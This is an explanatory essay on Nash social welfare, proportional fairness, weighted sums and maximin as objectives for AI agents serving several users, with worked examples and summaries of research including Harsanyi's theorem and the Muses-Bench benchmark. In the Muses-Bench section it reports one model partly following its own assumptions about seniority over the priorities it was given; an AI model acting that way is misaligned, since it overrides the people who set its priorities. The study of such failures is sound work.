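# Nash social welfare and proportional fairness as objectives for AI agents that serve several users

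## An agent with several users and the ways to score its choices

Nash social welfare scores an outcome that affects several people. It takes one number per person, measuring how well the outcome serves them, and computes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. Proportional fairness adds up the logarithms of the same numbers and leads to the same choices. Both ideas come from economics and engineering. Computer scientists have since proposed them as goals for AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf, when one agent serves several users.

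A household assistant that orders groceries for two people, Ana and Ben, is about the smallest case of an agent with several users. When both want bread and coffee, the assistant can buy what they ask for. But the weekly budget allows only one dessert, and Ana wants a lemon tart while Ben wants a chocolate cake. Neither will eat the other's choice, though both would accept vanilla ice cream. "Do what the user wants" doesn't determine which dessert to order. The assistant could follow whoever wrote last or whoever pays for the account, but each of those is already a rule for settling the conflict, and probably not one the household would choose if asked. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with a similar household that disagrees about dessert.

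Developers mostly train today's language models as if each model served one user at a time. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption through the training process. The example conversations have a single slot for "the user". Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's comparisons gives each answer a single score, which hides disagreements between people. When several people write to a model, the software typically puts their messages in the one user slot with names attached. The paper, which also introduces a test for multi-user agents called Muses-Bench, argues that an agent facing a conflict needs "an explicit arbitration rule", and that without one it may side with whoever sounds most assertive.

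Products already serve several users at once, although training has not caught up. In June 2026 Anthropic released an assistant for teams that use the workplace chat program Slack. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a single Claude in each channel that works with everybody there, and anyone can take over a task where a colleague left off. Cat Wu, a head of product at the company, told Fortune (2026) that its earlier tools were "very single player". The announcement describes how administrators set access permissions and spending limits, but it offers no rule for when two colleagues want incompatible things.

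*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such conflicts. The agents plan 650 trips for simulated families and groups of friends, with about four people per group whose wishes count. About 77% of the tasks contain at least one conflict between travellers, but the designers put the conflicts there, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real groups disagree. One measure is the group's average satisfaction, with a penalty for splitting the group up. Another is the satisfaction of the least satisfied traveller divided by that of the most satisfied. The researchers keep the two measures separate because a plan with a high average can still neglect somebody. This leaves open which plan an agent should choose when one has the higher average and the other the higher ratio.

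### Utilities, feasible outcomes and lotteries

A **utility** is a number for how well an outcome serves one user. Cheng and colleagues compute theirs from points. A plan gains two points for meeting a wish that a traveller marked as a must, and loses one for including something the traveller wanted to avoid. Other designers ask people for ratings or train a model to predict them. Unlike a ranking, any such number also indicates how strong a preference is. Endriss (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that a person may sensibly prefer chocolate to potatoes without being able to say that this preference is 2.5 times as strong as another.

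A **utility vector** lists the utilities of all users under one outcome, always in the same order. If the lemon tart is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, its utility vector is (10, 0). The **feasible set** contains every utility vector that the agent can bring about. For the household it has three members:

- Option 1, the lemon tart, gives (10, 0).
- Option 2, the chocolate cake, gives (0, 10).
- Option 3, the ice cream, gives (4, 4).

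The comparison between (10, 0) and (4, 4) comes from Fan and colleagues; option 2 is the mirror image of option 1.

An outcome is **Pareto optimal** when no user can do better without another doing worse. If the shop also sold a stale sponge cake worth (3, 4), the assistant could rule it out, since the ice cream is better for Ana and no worse for Ben. Almost everyone accepts this test because it doesn't require comparing Ana's utility with Ben's. But it does very little to narrow the choice, since all three desserts pass. Endriss notes that even giving everything to one person is Pareto optimal, provided that this person always wants more.

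The agent may also use a **lottery**, which picks an outcome at random with stated probabilities. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose between the tart and the cake, Ana and Ben each have an expected utility of 5, meaning their average over many tosses, but on any given evening one of them still gets 0.

A **welfare function**, W, turns a utility vector into one number. The agent's task is then to choose the feasible decision whose utility vector has the highest W, which *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) proposes as a general framework for fair decisions by AI systems. Budgets and other limits determine which decisions are feasible, while W reflects judgements about how to trade one person's interests against another's.

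### Three welfare functions

Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the utilities of n users. The most common welfare function is the **weighted sum**:

W(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

In a weighted sum of utilities, each user's **weight** w is a fixed number, zero or greater, that sets how much that user counts. Machine-learning papers call this sum linear scalarization. With equal weights it is the utilitarian sum, which ranks outcomes the same way as the average. Yang and colleagues use a weighted sum as the objective of a multi-user agent. Their weights come from outside, for example from a company's chain of command, and they add strict limits on who may overrule whom and who may see what. The utilitarian sum does not depend on how utility is divided among users. In an example from Endriss, 101 for one person and 0 for the other scores higher than 50 for each.

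**Nash social welfare** multiplies where the weighted sum adds:

NSW(u) = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

The root only restores the scale, so that two users with 4 each score 4 and not 16. It does not affect which outcome wins, because a larger product always has a larger root. Taking logarithms leaves the order alone too, and turns the product into a sum. That gives the objective of **proportional fairness**:

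log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ

The name "proportional fairness" fits because equal percentage gains add equal amounts to a logarithm. Raising Ana from 2 to 3 counts as much as raising Ben from 4 to 6, because each gains 50%. Multiplying therefore favours balance while still taking the total into account. Endriss compares (4, 4) with (2, 6). Both add up to 8, but the products are 16 and 12.

Zero also matters for a product in a way it does not for a sum, because one user at zero brings the whole score to zero, however well the others do. The logarithm of zero is undefined, but by convention it is treated as minus infinity, which ranks such outcomes last. The formula does not work with negative utilities, which a points system like the one for group travel can produce. Anyone who multiplies utilities must therefore choose a **zero point**, the outcome that counts as utility zero for a user.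 This is often what the user would get with no agreement or no service.

The remaining rule, **maximin**, looks only at the user who does worst:

W(u) = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Many papers call scoring an outcome by its worst-off user egalitarian, or Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. When two outcomes tie on the worst-off user, a common refinement is to compare the second worst-off, then the third, and so on.

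The three rules score the household's desserts as follows.

| Option | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Sum, equal weights | Nash social welfare | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lemon tart | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Chocolate cake | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Ice cream | (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 4 |

An assistant that maximises the sum buys either the tart or the cake, which tie. Giving Ana slightly more weight than Ben breaks the tie in favour of the tart, but no weights make the ice cream win. The assistant buys the ice cream under both Nash social welfare and maximin.

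Those last two rules agree here only because each rejected dessert leaves somebody with nothing. Suppose a different shop offered (1, 12), (3, 6) and (4, 4). The sum is highest for (1, 12), at 13. The product is highest for (3, 6), at 18 against 12 and 16. The minimum is highest for (4, 4). Each rule now selects a different dessert, and all three are Pareto optimal.

### One family with a dial

The equal-weight average, Nash social welfare and maximin are all members of one family, the **power means**. For a parameter p, the score is

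Mₚ(u) = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The formula raises each utility to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root of that average. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but its value approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, so the Nash rule is used there. As p falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the smallest utility. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define this family of scores for utilities strictly above zero and use the fact that the score never falls as p rises.

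For the vector (2, 8), the power mean is 5 at p = 1, 4.5 at p = 0.5, 4 at p = 0, and 3.2 at p = −1, and it approaches 2 as p decreases further. The lower p is, the less Ben's 8 can make up for Ana's 2.

The same calculation shows where the household assistant's choice switches. For p between 0 and 1, the lemon tart scores 10 / 2^(1/p), while the ice cream scores 4 at every p. The two scores are equal at p ≈ 0.76. The tart wins above that value, and the ice cream wins everywhere below it, including under the Nash rule (p = 0) and maximin. The example therefore counts against the plain sum and rules very close to it, but choosing the Nash rule over p = 0.5 or p = −1 needs a different kind of argument. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can sometimes produce a dramatically different plan of action.

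Some authors replace p with a parameter α, equal to 1 − p, and read it as aversion to inequality. Chen and Hooker give the usual formula, known as alpha fairness, which adds up u^(1−α) over all users and divides by 1 − α, or adds up the logarithms of u when α = 1. It ranks outcomes exactly as the power mean with p = 1 − α does. Setting α = 0 gives the sum, α = 1 gives the Nash rule, and letting α go to infinity gives maximin.

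Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, estimated α from a survey of 2,068 people in the United Kingdom, who rated how important it is to raise the life satisfaction of people at different starting levels. The median estimate was 0.48, roughly midway between adding and multiplying. An assistant with that α would buy the ice cream, since its choice switches at α ≈ 0.24. The comparison is loose because life satisfaction matters much more than a choice of dessert.

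### Nash equilibrium, and agents that take one side

Nash social welfare is different from the Nash equilibrium, John Nash's more famous idea. Nash social welfare goes back to his separate work on bargaining and concerns a single decision-maker, here the agent, who ranks outcomes for a group. A Nash equilibrium concerns several decision-makers, each with a strategy, and holds when none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. It can be bad for everyone involved. The two ideas are easy to confuse in the literature on language models, where a training method called Nash Learning from Human Feedback takes its name from the equilibrium.

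An agent can also deal with several people while working for only one of them. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study agents that act for a principal, the person who gives the instructions, against a counterparty with other interests. In one case, an agent sells a used car for an owner who asks 15,000 dollars, would accept 12,000, and wants that minimum kept secret. The buyer presses for the lowest price. Splitting the difference would be a failure, because the agent owes the owner loyalty and the buyer has no term in its welfare function. Ana and Ben, by contrast, are both principals. If Ana alone employed the assistant and sent it to bargain with Ben over the dessert, it should try to get the lemon tart instead of aiming for the vector (4, 4).

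## The case for adding up weighted utilities

The weighted sum does badly in the dessert example, where no choice of weights makes the assistant buy the ice cream. Its defenders reply that anyone who rejects the sum has to accept something worse. Their main argument is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had argued for promoting everyone's well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that these earlier utilitarians took it for granted that different people's well-being should be added up.

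### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns choices under risk, so it uses utilities from expected utility theory, which apply to lotteries. Suppose Ana is indifferent between the ice cream and a lottery with a 40% chance of the lemon tart and a 60% chance of the chocolate cake. If her utility is 10 for the tart and 0 for the cake, it is 4 for the ice cream.

This method works only for someone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that she can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if she likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then she likes P at least as much as R. According to continuity, anything that ranks between two lotteries is exactly as good as some mixture of them. The remaining axiom, **independence**, does most of the work. For any lotteries P, Q and R, and any probability p above zero, P is at least as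 good as Q exactly when

p chance of P, otherwise R, is at least as good as p chance of Q, otherwise R.

A risk that two options share should therefore not affect the choice between them. If Ana prefers the tart to the ice cream, she should still ask for the tart when there is a one in ten chance that the shop is closed, because if it is closed she would get neither. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility.

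Harsanyi's step was to apply the same axioms to a group. His theorem has three premises:

- Each user's preferences satisfy the axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too. For a shared assistant, these are the preferences on which it acts for its users.
- Whenever every user is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the users' utilities, plus a constant that never affects a choice. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists "an AI agent acting in the interest of a collection of humans" as a possible application, along with families and the European Union.

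### How the proof works

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that uses little more than coin tosses. Ana's and Ben's utilities each run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and W(a, b) is the group's utility when Ana's utility is a and Ben's is b, with W(0, 0) set to 0.

1. Start with outcomes in which Ben gets his worst. By the definition of utility, Ana is indifferent between something worth a and a lottery that gives her the best with probability a and the worst otherwise. Ben gets 0 either way, so he is indifferent too, and therefore so is the group. This means that W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). Call the fixed number W(1, 0) Ana's weight, w₁. In the same way, W(0, b) = w₂b.
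2. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0), so that Ana and Ben win or lose together. In the other, heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b), so that exactly one of them wins. Ana has an even chance of a in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of b. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss to the other, so the group must be indifferent as well.
3. The group's expected utility is ½W(a, b) when they win or lose together, and ½w₁a + ½w₂b when only one wins. Setting the two equal and doubling gives W(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

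Somebody who cares about equality may balk at the comparison of the two tosses, since winning or losing together never leaves one person behind.

The proof also assumes that any outcome for one user can occur together with any outcome for the other. This fails when, for example, a household can afford only one dessert and so cannot give Ana the tart and Ben the cake. Hänni's proof does not need this assumption. It treats each user's utilities for all the possible outcomes as a vector. If the group's vector were not a weighted sum of the users' vectors plus a constant, some small shift of probability between outcomes would change the group's expected utility without changing any user's, which would contradict the third premise.

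### What it costs to reject the sum

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI that serves all of humanity. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew and understood more.) The post argues that if such an AI satisfies the axioms but maximises anything other than a weighted sum, it can choose an option that everyone considers worse than an available alternative.

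The household assistant can run into the same problem. Suppose it can also toss a coin between the tart and the cake. Ana and Ben each expect 5 from the toss and 4 from the ice cream, so both prefer the toss. An assistant that uses Nash social welfare could score each result of the toss and then average the scores. Each result gives one user a utility of 0, so the toss scores 0 and the assistant buys ice cream against both users' wishes. If it instead scores the expected utilities, (5, 5), the toss scores 5 and beats the ice cream. But the tart and the cake still score 0 each, so the assistant ranks the toss above both desserts it can lead to. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be no better than either.

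With equal weights, the sum ranks the coin toss equal to the tart and the cake, and all three above the ice cream. A defender of the sum can therefore use the dessert example against the critics, arguing that the ice cream was the mistake because both users would rather have tossed a coin. Critics who think the toss is fairer than simply buying the tart reject independence for groups instead.

The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* objects to the argument as a whole. Each premise looks harmless alone, but together they require that the value of an average always equals the average of the values. The post illustrates this with holidays that differ only in distance and length. Analogous premises would force the value of a holiday to be distance plus length, however one measured distance, and would rule out a preference for long trips only when they are far away, which seems absurd. The objection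 shows how much the premises exclude, though it does not identify an error in the proof. In particular, they exclude the view that a gain for Ben matters more when Ana is already doing well, which underlies both Nash social welfare and maximin. Someone who holds this view can reject the theorem's conclusion, but only by giving up one of the premises.

### Weights and units

The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. In Harsanyi's original version they can even be negative. Hänni notes that a group that maximised minus the sum of everyone's utilities would still be indifferent whenever all its members were. A stronger premise excludes negative weights, namely that if no user prefers P to Q, the group doesn't either. The introductory article *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* points out that equal weights need a further assumption. Harsanyi argued for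 equal weights separately, by imagining a rational observer with an equal chance of taking each person's place and having that person's tastes. Such an observer would maximise the average of everyone's utilities.

But "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by 100, so that the tart counts as 1,000 instead of 10, doesn't change her choices among lotteries. Unless her weight shrinks to match, though, she gets her way far more often. Choosing weights is therefore the same decision as choosing units, and it depends on whether there is any sound way to compare users' utilities.

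The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also questioned whether utilities derived from lotteries measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a person whose utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes them cautious about gambling with it. If everyone is like this, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have about 3.2, so adding utilities favours the equal split. If utility were instead the logarithm of well-being, adding utilities would be equivalent to multiplying well-being, which is the Nash rule. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory provided one, so the dispute is largely about words.

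Designers of AI agents can't dismiss the doubt so easily, because they have to put actual numbers into the sum. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding star ratings, or points like those that Cheng and colleagues award to travel plans, only if those numbers reflect how users choose between lotteries.

### Practical reasons for adding

Several arguments for the weighted sum do not depend on Harsanyi. One is that, with equal weights, maximizing the sum by definition gets the most total utility out of a limited budget, provided users' utilities are measured in comparable units.

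A larger total can also benefit everyone if users can compensate one another. Suppose utilities are measured in euros, so that Ana would pay 10 for the tart and either she or Ben would pay 4 for the ice cream. The assistant buys the tart, and Ana gives Ben 5 euros. Each ends up with 5 instead of the 4 they would get from the ice cream. For any number of users, if the largest possible total is S and another outcome has total T, the users can divide S so that everyone gets what they would have had under that outcome, with S − T left over to share.

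The argument is strong when payments are actually made, but then buying the tart is also best under the Nash rule, because (5, 5) has the highest product of all the ways to divide 10. The rules then differ only in that Nash social welfare requires the payment, while the sum is the same with or without it. If no payment is made, Ben has nothing, and it does him little good that Ana could have compensated him.

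For engineers, the most important advantage may be that expectations pass through a sum:

E[w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ] = w₁E[u₁] + … + wₙE[uₙ]

Here E stands for the average over all chance outcomes. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to maximize its expected total reward. With a weighted sum, a designer can add up the users' rewards at every step and use any standard algorithm on the result. The Nash rule can't be simplified this way because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. For the coin toss between tart and cake, the average of the products is 0, but the product of the averages is 25.

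Weights can also express authority or urgency. A hospital's assistant might give a nurse with an emergency a weight of 3 and a colleague planning next month's shifts a weight of 1, so that a unit of utility for the nurse counts as much as three for the colleague. Other people can read these weights and dispute them. The Nash rule can also use weights, as exponents, but these are harder to interpret because the rate at which it trades one user's utility for another's depends on how much each already has.

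### The weighted sum in current AI research

Researchers who train language models on human feedback often aim to maximize the average utility of the whole population, which is a sum with equal weights. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, justify this aim with Harsanyi's theorem and show that the usual training method, which fits a single reward model as if everyone had the same tastes, misses it. Suppose that 70% of people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, with utilities of 1 and 0, while the other 30% rate A at −10 and B at 0. The average utility of A is −2.3, so B is better. But however strongly people dislike A, they can only vote against it once per comparison. Under the standard model of noisy choices, A still wins about 51% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score A higher.

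The sign estimator is a proposed remedy. It replaces the usual training objective, which tries to match the proportion of votes for each answer, with one that only counts how often the reward model and the voter favour the same answer. It provably recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In the example with answers A and B, the utilities are lopsided, and the sign estimator would also get the ranking wrong because the majority favours A.

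To test the method on more realistic data, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people based on real people's survey answers. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. The standard method disagreed with the population's average preferences on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. The sign estimator therefore comes closer to the equal-weight sum, but the experiment has no bearing on whether that sum is the right target. The link to Harsanyi is also loose because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, their utilities describe outcomes that are certain, not lotteries.

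Yang and colleagues describe a multi-user agent that maximises a weighted sum of users' utilities within strict limits. They tested 26 language models on three kinds of office task in Muses-Bench. In the first, users with different levels of authority send conflicting instructions, and the language model must decide which ones should stand and carry those out. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to the development of new models while an engineer asks to continue. In the second, it guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and must answer authorised users while refusing everyone else. In the third, it finds a meeting time for people with different schedules, some of whom reveal their constraints only when asked.

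Conflict between users made nearly all the models less accurate at carrying out instructions. The table gives some of the results. The selection score measures how well a model picks the right instructions, and it falls when the model accepts wrong ones or rejects right ones.

| Model | Selection score | Accuracy, compatible instructions | Accuracy, conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 94.2% | 86.8% |
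| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 86% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1 | 64% | 50% |

Some of the drop may have causes other than the conflict. For four models, the researchers took the conflicting cases and presented each request from the highest-ranking users by itself. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 6 for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, they gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and stated that titles did not matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by about 7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on its own assumptions about seniority instead of the priorities it was given. The other three models showed no clear change.

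The remaining tasks were difficult in other ways. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked confidential information (its privacy score was 99.9), but it gave authorised users what they asked for only about 60% of the time. The best model at scheduling, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80% of cases.

Muses-Bench tests whether models follow priorities that someone has already set, not whether they make fair trade-offs. In the conflict task, the weights are so lopsided that a higher-ranking user always wins, however little that user gains and however much the others lose. The confidentiality task relies on a list of authorised people. The scheduling task uses equal weights, but success means finding a time that every required person can attend. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. They also warn that their fixed hierarchy is part of the test, not a recommendation,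 and that an assistant that simply favours senior staff could reinforce existing power inequalities.

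## How a weighted sum can leave a user with nothing

An agent has one hour to divide between Ana and Ben. An hour of its work is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and the last minute helps each of them as much as the first. If Ana gets a share t of the hour, her utility is 3t and Ben's is 2(1 − t). With equal weights the total is

3t + 2(1 − t) = 2 + t

The weighted sum keeps growing until t = 1, so an agent that maximises it spends the whole hour on Ana and produces the utility vector (3, 0). Giving each user half an hour would have produced (1.5, 1).

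Raising Ben's weight does not ensure that both users get time. If Ana's weight stays at 1 and Ben's is w, the total becomes 2w + (3 − 2w)t, so the sign of 3 − 2w determines who gets the hour. Ben gets nothing if w is below 1.5, and Ana gets nothing if it is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, the total is 3 however the agent divides the hour, so the even split that the Nash rule would choose ties with every other division, including (3, 0).

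### Corner solutions

Mathematicians call such a result a **corner solution**. Along a straight edge of the feasible set, a weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so the agent can always do at least as well at one end of the edge as in the middle. The problem gets worse with more users. If each user i gains gᵢ per hour of the agent's time, the agent gives all its time to the user with the largest weighted gain, wᵢ × gᵢ, so with a thousand users and no ties, 999 get nothing.

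A cap on what one person can receive spreads the benefits further, but the users ranked last still get nothing. Chen and Hooker simulated a bank with 5,000 to lend and 200 applicants taken from a German credit dataset. Each applicant asked for a random amount up to 100, so the money covered about half of the total requested. An applicant's utility was the size of the loan times the predicted probability of repaying it. To maximise the sum of these utilities, the bank grants requests in full, starting with the applicant most likely to repay, until the money runs out. Older applicants, more of whom were good credit risks, received a larger share of what they had asked for than younger ones. Proportional fairness made the shares more even but lowered the overall approval rate.

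*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a simulated server that streams video to three users over a wireless channel. The server has a fixed amount of transmission power, and a user with poor reception needs more of it for the same picture. When the server maximised the sum of the frame rates, it gave the power to the users who got the most frames per unit of power and left the others with little or none.

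For AI agents that learn from rewards, the set of achievable expected utilities usually has straight edges. Such an agent follows a **policy**, a rule for choosing actions. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) that if a policy may choose at random, the achievable vectors of expected utilities form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. So for any weights, at least one policy that never randomises maximises the weighted sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses this fact to narrow the search for good policies.

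Compromises tend to lie in the middle of a flat face of the set of achievable utilities. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that give two users utilities of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every random mixture of the two actions is Pareto optimal. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum can choose a mixture only when the weights are equal, and then both actions and all their mixtures score the same. The agent may therefore choose the even mixture, but the designer can't set weights that make it do so.

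### Outcomes that no weights select

The household's desserts show a different failure, in which no choice of weights selects the ice cream. If Ana has weight w and Ben has weight 1 − w, the lemon tart, (10, 0), scores 10w, the chocolate cake, (0, 10), scores 10(1 − w), and the ice cream, (4, 4), always scores 4. At least one of the two weights must be 0.5 or more, so either the tart or the cake scores at least 5 and beats the ice cream. If the ice cream were worth 6 to each of them, it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

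We can plot each outcome as a point, with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. For given weights, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards, without turning it, until it reaches the last feasible point it can touch. The agent chooses that point.

The Pareto optimal points form the **frontier**, the outer edge of the feasible set. If the frontier bulges outwards like the rim of a plate, the line can touch any point on it, given the right slope. But if the frontier has a dent, the line rests on the points at either side and never reaches the ones in between. The ice cream sits in such a dent. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that summing objectives tends to produce extreme solutions, so the method is risky for anyone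 who doesn't know the shape of the frontier in advance.

A dent can also prevent a weighted sum from choosing a compromise when nobody is at risk of getting zero. In the shop that offered (1, 12), (3, 6) and (4, 4), the Nash rule chose (3, 6), but no weights select it. As Ana's weight w rises from 0 to 1, the best choice under the weighted sum switches directly from (1, 12) to (4, 4) at w = 8/11, or about 0.73.

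A weighted sum can never select an outcome if some lottery over the available outcomes would give every user more on average, and it can select any other outcome under some weights. In this shop, a 30% chance of (1, 12) and a 70% chance of (4, 4) is worth (3.1, 6.4) on average, which is better than (3, 6) for both users. In the ice cream example, the lottery is the coin toss that Ana and Ben both preferred, so the defence of the sum based on that toss applies to every outcome that no weights select. The defence is good if the users are content with averages, but it helps less if the agent has to pick one dessert without randomising. For agents that may not randomise, Qiu and colleagues show that some Pareto optimal policies are not the best under any weights.

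It is less clear how often real problems have dents that matter. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a method for improving the software around a language model for several objectives at once. The method avoids weighted sums because they can miss whole regions of a dented frontier. But the objectives hardly conflicted on the paper's own benchmarks. On one of them, SecRepoBench, a single version of the software was best on both objectives in the last round of tuning. A weighted sum is also safe for users who all want the same thing, as when Ana and Ben both ask for bread and coffee.

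### Why new weights move the neglect elsewhere

Fan and colleagues begin their paper with an invented delivery company that puts a learning agent in charge and rewards it for completed deliveries. The number of deliveries goes up. Some days later, customers in certain places complain that their service has become much worse. The company assures them that the AI is still learning, but a week later nothing has changed. When its engineers raise the reward for deliveries to the neglected places, the agent neglects others instead. Fan and colleagues suggest that such an agent might favour tightly packed areas, where a van can make many deliveries quickly, and that it would keep favouring the same customers every day.

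When a weighted sum leaves some districts without service, engineers can't fix the problem by adjusting the weights, because every van still goes to the district with the highest score, which is its weight times the deliveries a van can make there. If a van can make 30 deliveries a day in one district, 20 in a second and 15 in a third, then with equal weights all the vans go to the first. Raising the second district's weight to 1.4 brings its score to 28, which is still below 30, so no vans move and the engineers may well conclude that the weight is still too low. At 1.6 the score is 32, and every van moves to the second district. The first district then has no service, and the third still has none.

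Weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 would bring all three scores to 30. Every division of the vans would then give the same weighted sum, including one that sends them all to a single district. If a road closure meant one fewer delivery a day in the first district, the tie would break and the highest sum would leave that district with no vans. In a simulated taxi service, Fan and colleagues could find no weights under which the agent served every route.

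Real systems are harder to tune than this because the engineers don't know the 30, 20 and 15. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) observes that choosing weights can be as hard as the learning problem, even for experts, because an objective's weight has no simple relation to how well the final policy performs on it.

### When the sum leaves nobody out

The sixtieth minute is often worth less to Ana than the first, but the example so far has assumed they are worth the same. Suppose instead that four times as much time only doubles the benefit, so that Ana's utility is 3√t and Ben's is 2√(1 − t). With equal weights, the agent now gives Ben about 18 minutes, and his share changes smoothly with his weight.

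| Ben's weight (Ana's is 1) | Ben's minutes, steady gains | Ben's minutes, diminishing gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 28 |
| 1.5 | anything from 0 to 60 | 30 |
| 1.6 | 60 | 32 |
| 2 | 60 | 38 |

With diminishing gains, Ben gets some time only if his first minute, multiplied by his weight, is worth more than Ana's last minute multiplied by hers. If the value of the agent's time to Ana falls from 3 an hour at the start to 2.5 at the end, while its value to Ben stays at 2, Ben still gets nothing under equal weights.

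The frontier in that last case bulges outwards, but only slightly. Between the weights 1.25 and 1.5, Ben's share grows steadily from nothing to the whole hour, and at 1.375 the two get half an hour each. When the frontier bulges, the designer can reach any compromise by choosing the right weights, but a weight of 1.25 or less still leaves Ben with nothing.

A more direct repair is to guarantee each user a minimum and maximise the sum subject to that. If Ben must get at least 15 minutes, and gains are steady and weights equal, the agent gives him exactly 15 and Ana 45. Ana's utility is then 2.25 and Ben's is 0.5, so the total falls from 3 to 2.75. With steady gains, a user who would otherwise get nothing receives only the minimum. In the dessert example, a minimum utility of 1 for each person rules out the tart and the cake, so the assistant buys the ice cream. A minimum of 5 would rule out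 all three. Someone therefore has to decide what minimum each user is owed, which can't be derived from the weights or the sum.

A designer also can't always translate such guarantees back into weights. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must monitor two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible in a neutral zone between them. From the neutral zone it can move to either region, and from a region it can either stay or go back. A policy that chooses between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

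No fixed weights make this policy the only optimal one. Suppose time in the neutral zone has weight 1. If one region has a weight above 1 and above the other region's, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both regions have weights below 1, the agent returns to the neutral zone at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions. If all the weights are 1, all policies score the same.

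Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by letting the weights change while the agent runs. A region's weight rises while the agent is behind on its guarantee and falls once it is ahead. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every guarantee, provided that some policy could exceed all the minimums. In a larger simulation with four regions, whose minimum shares were 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs met the requirements. But each run lasted 200,000 steps, and this kind of agent can meet its guarantees by alternating between extremes, so a good long-run average may be of little use to someone who needs help this afternoon.

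### Is the neglect a measuring error?

Defenders of the weighted sum reply that if the utilities in all these examples are correct, the neglect is justified. Moving half an hour from Ana to Ben lowers her utility by 1.5 and raises his by only 1. If Ben needed the time more because he has none, they argue, his first minutes would be worth more to him than 2 an hour, and his utilities should already reflect that. On this view, a shocking result from a weighted sum is a sign that somebody has measured the utilities badly.

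This is probably what went wrong at the delivery company. Its agent counted completed deliveries, so it valued a town's thirtieth parcel of the day as much as a remote village's only parcel. If it had better measured what deliveries are worth to people, it might have served the village without giving it any special weight.

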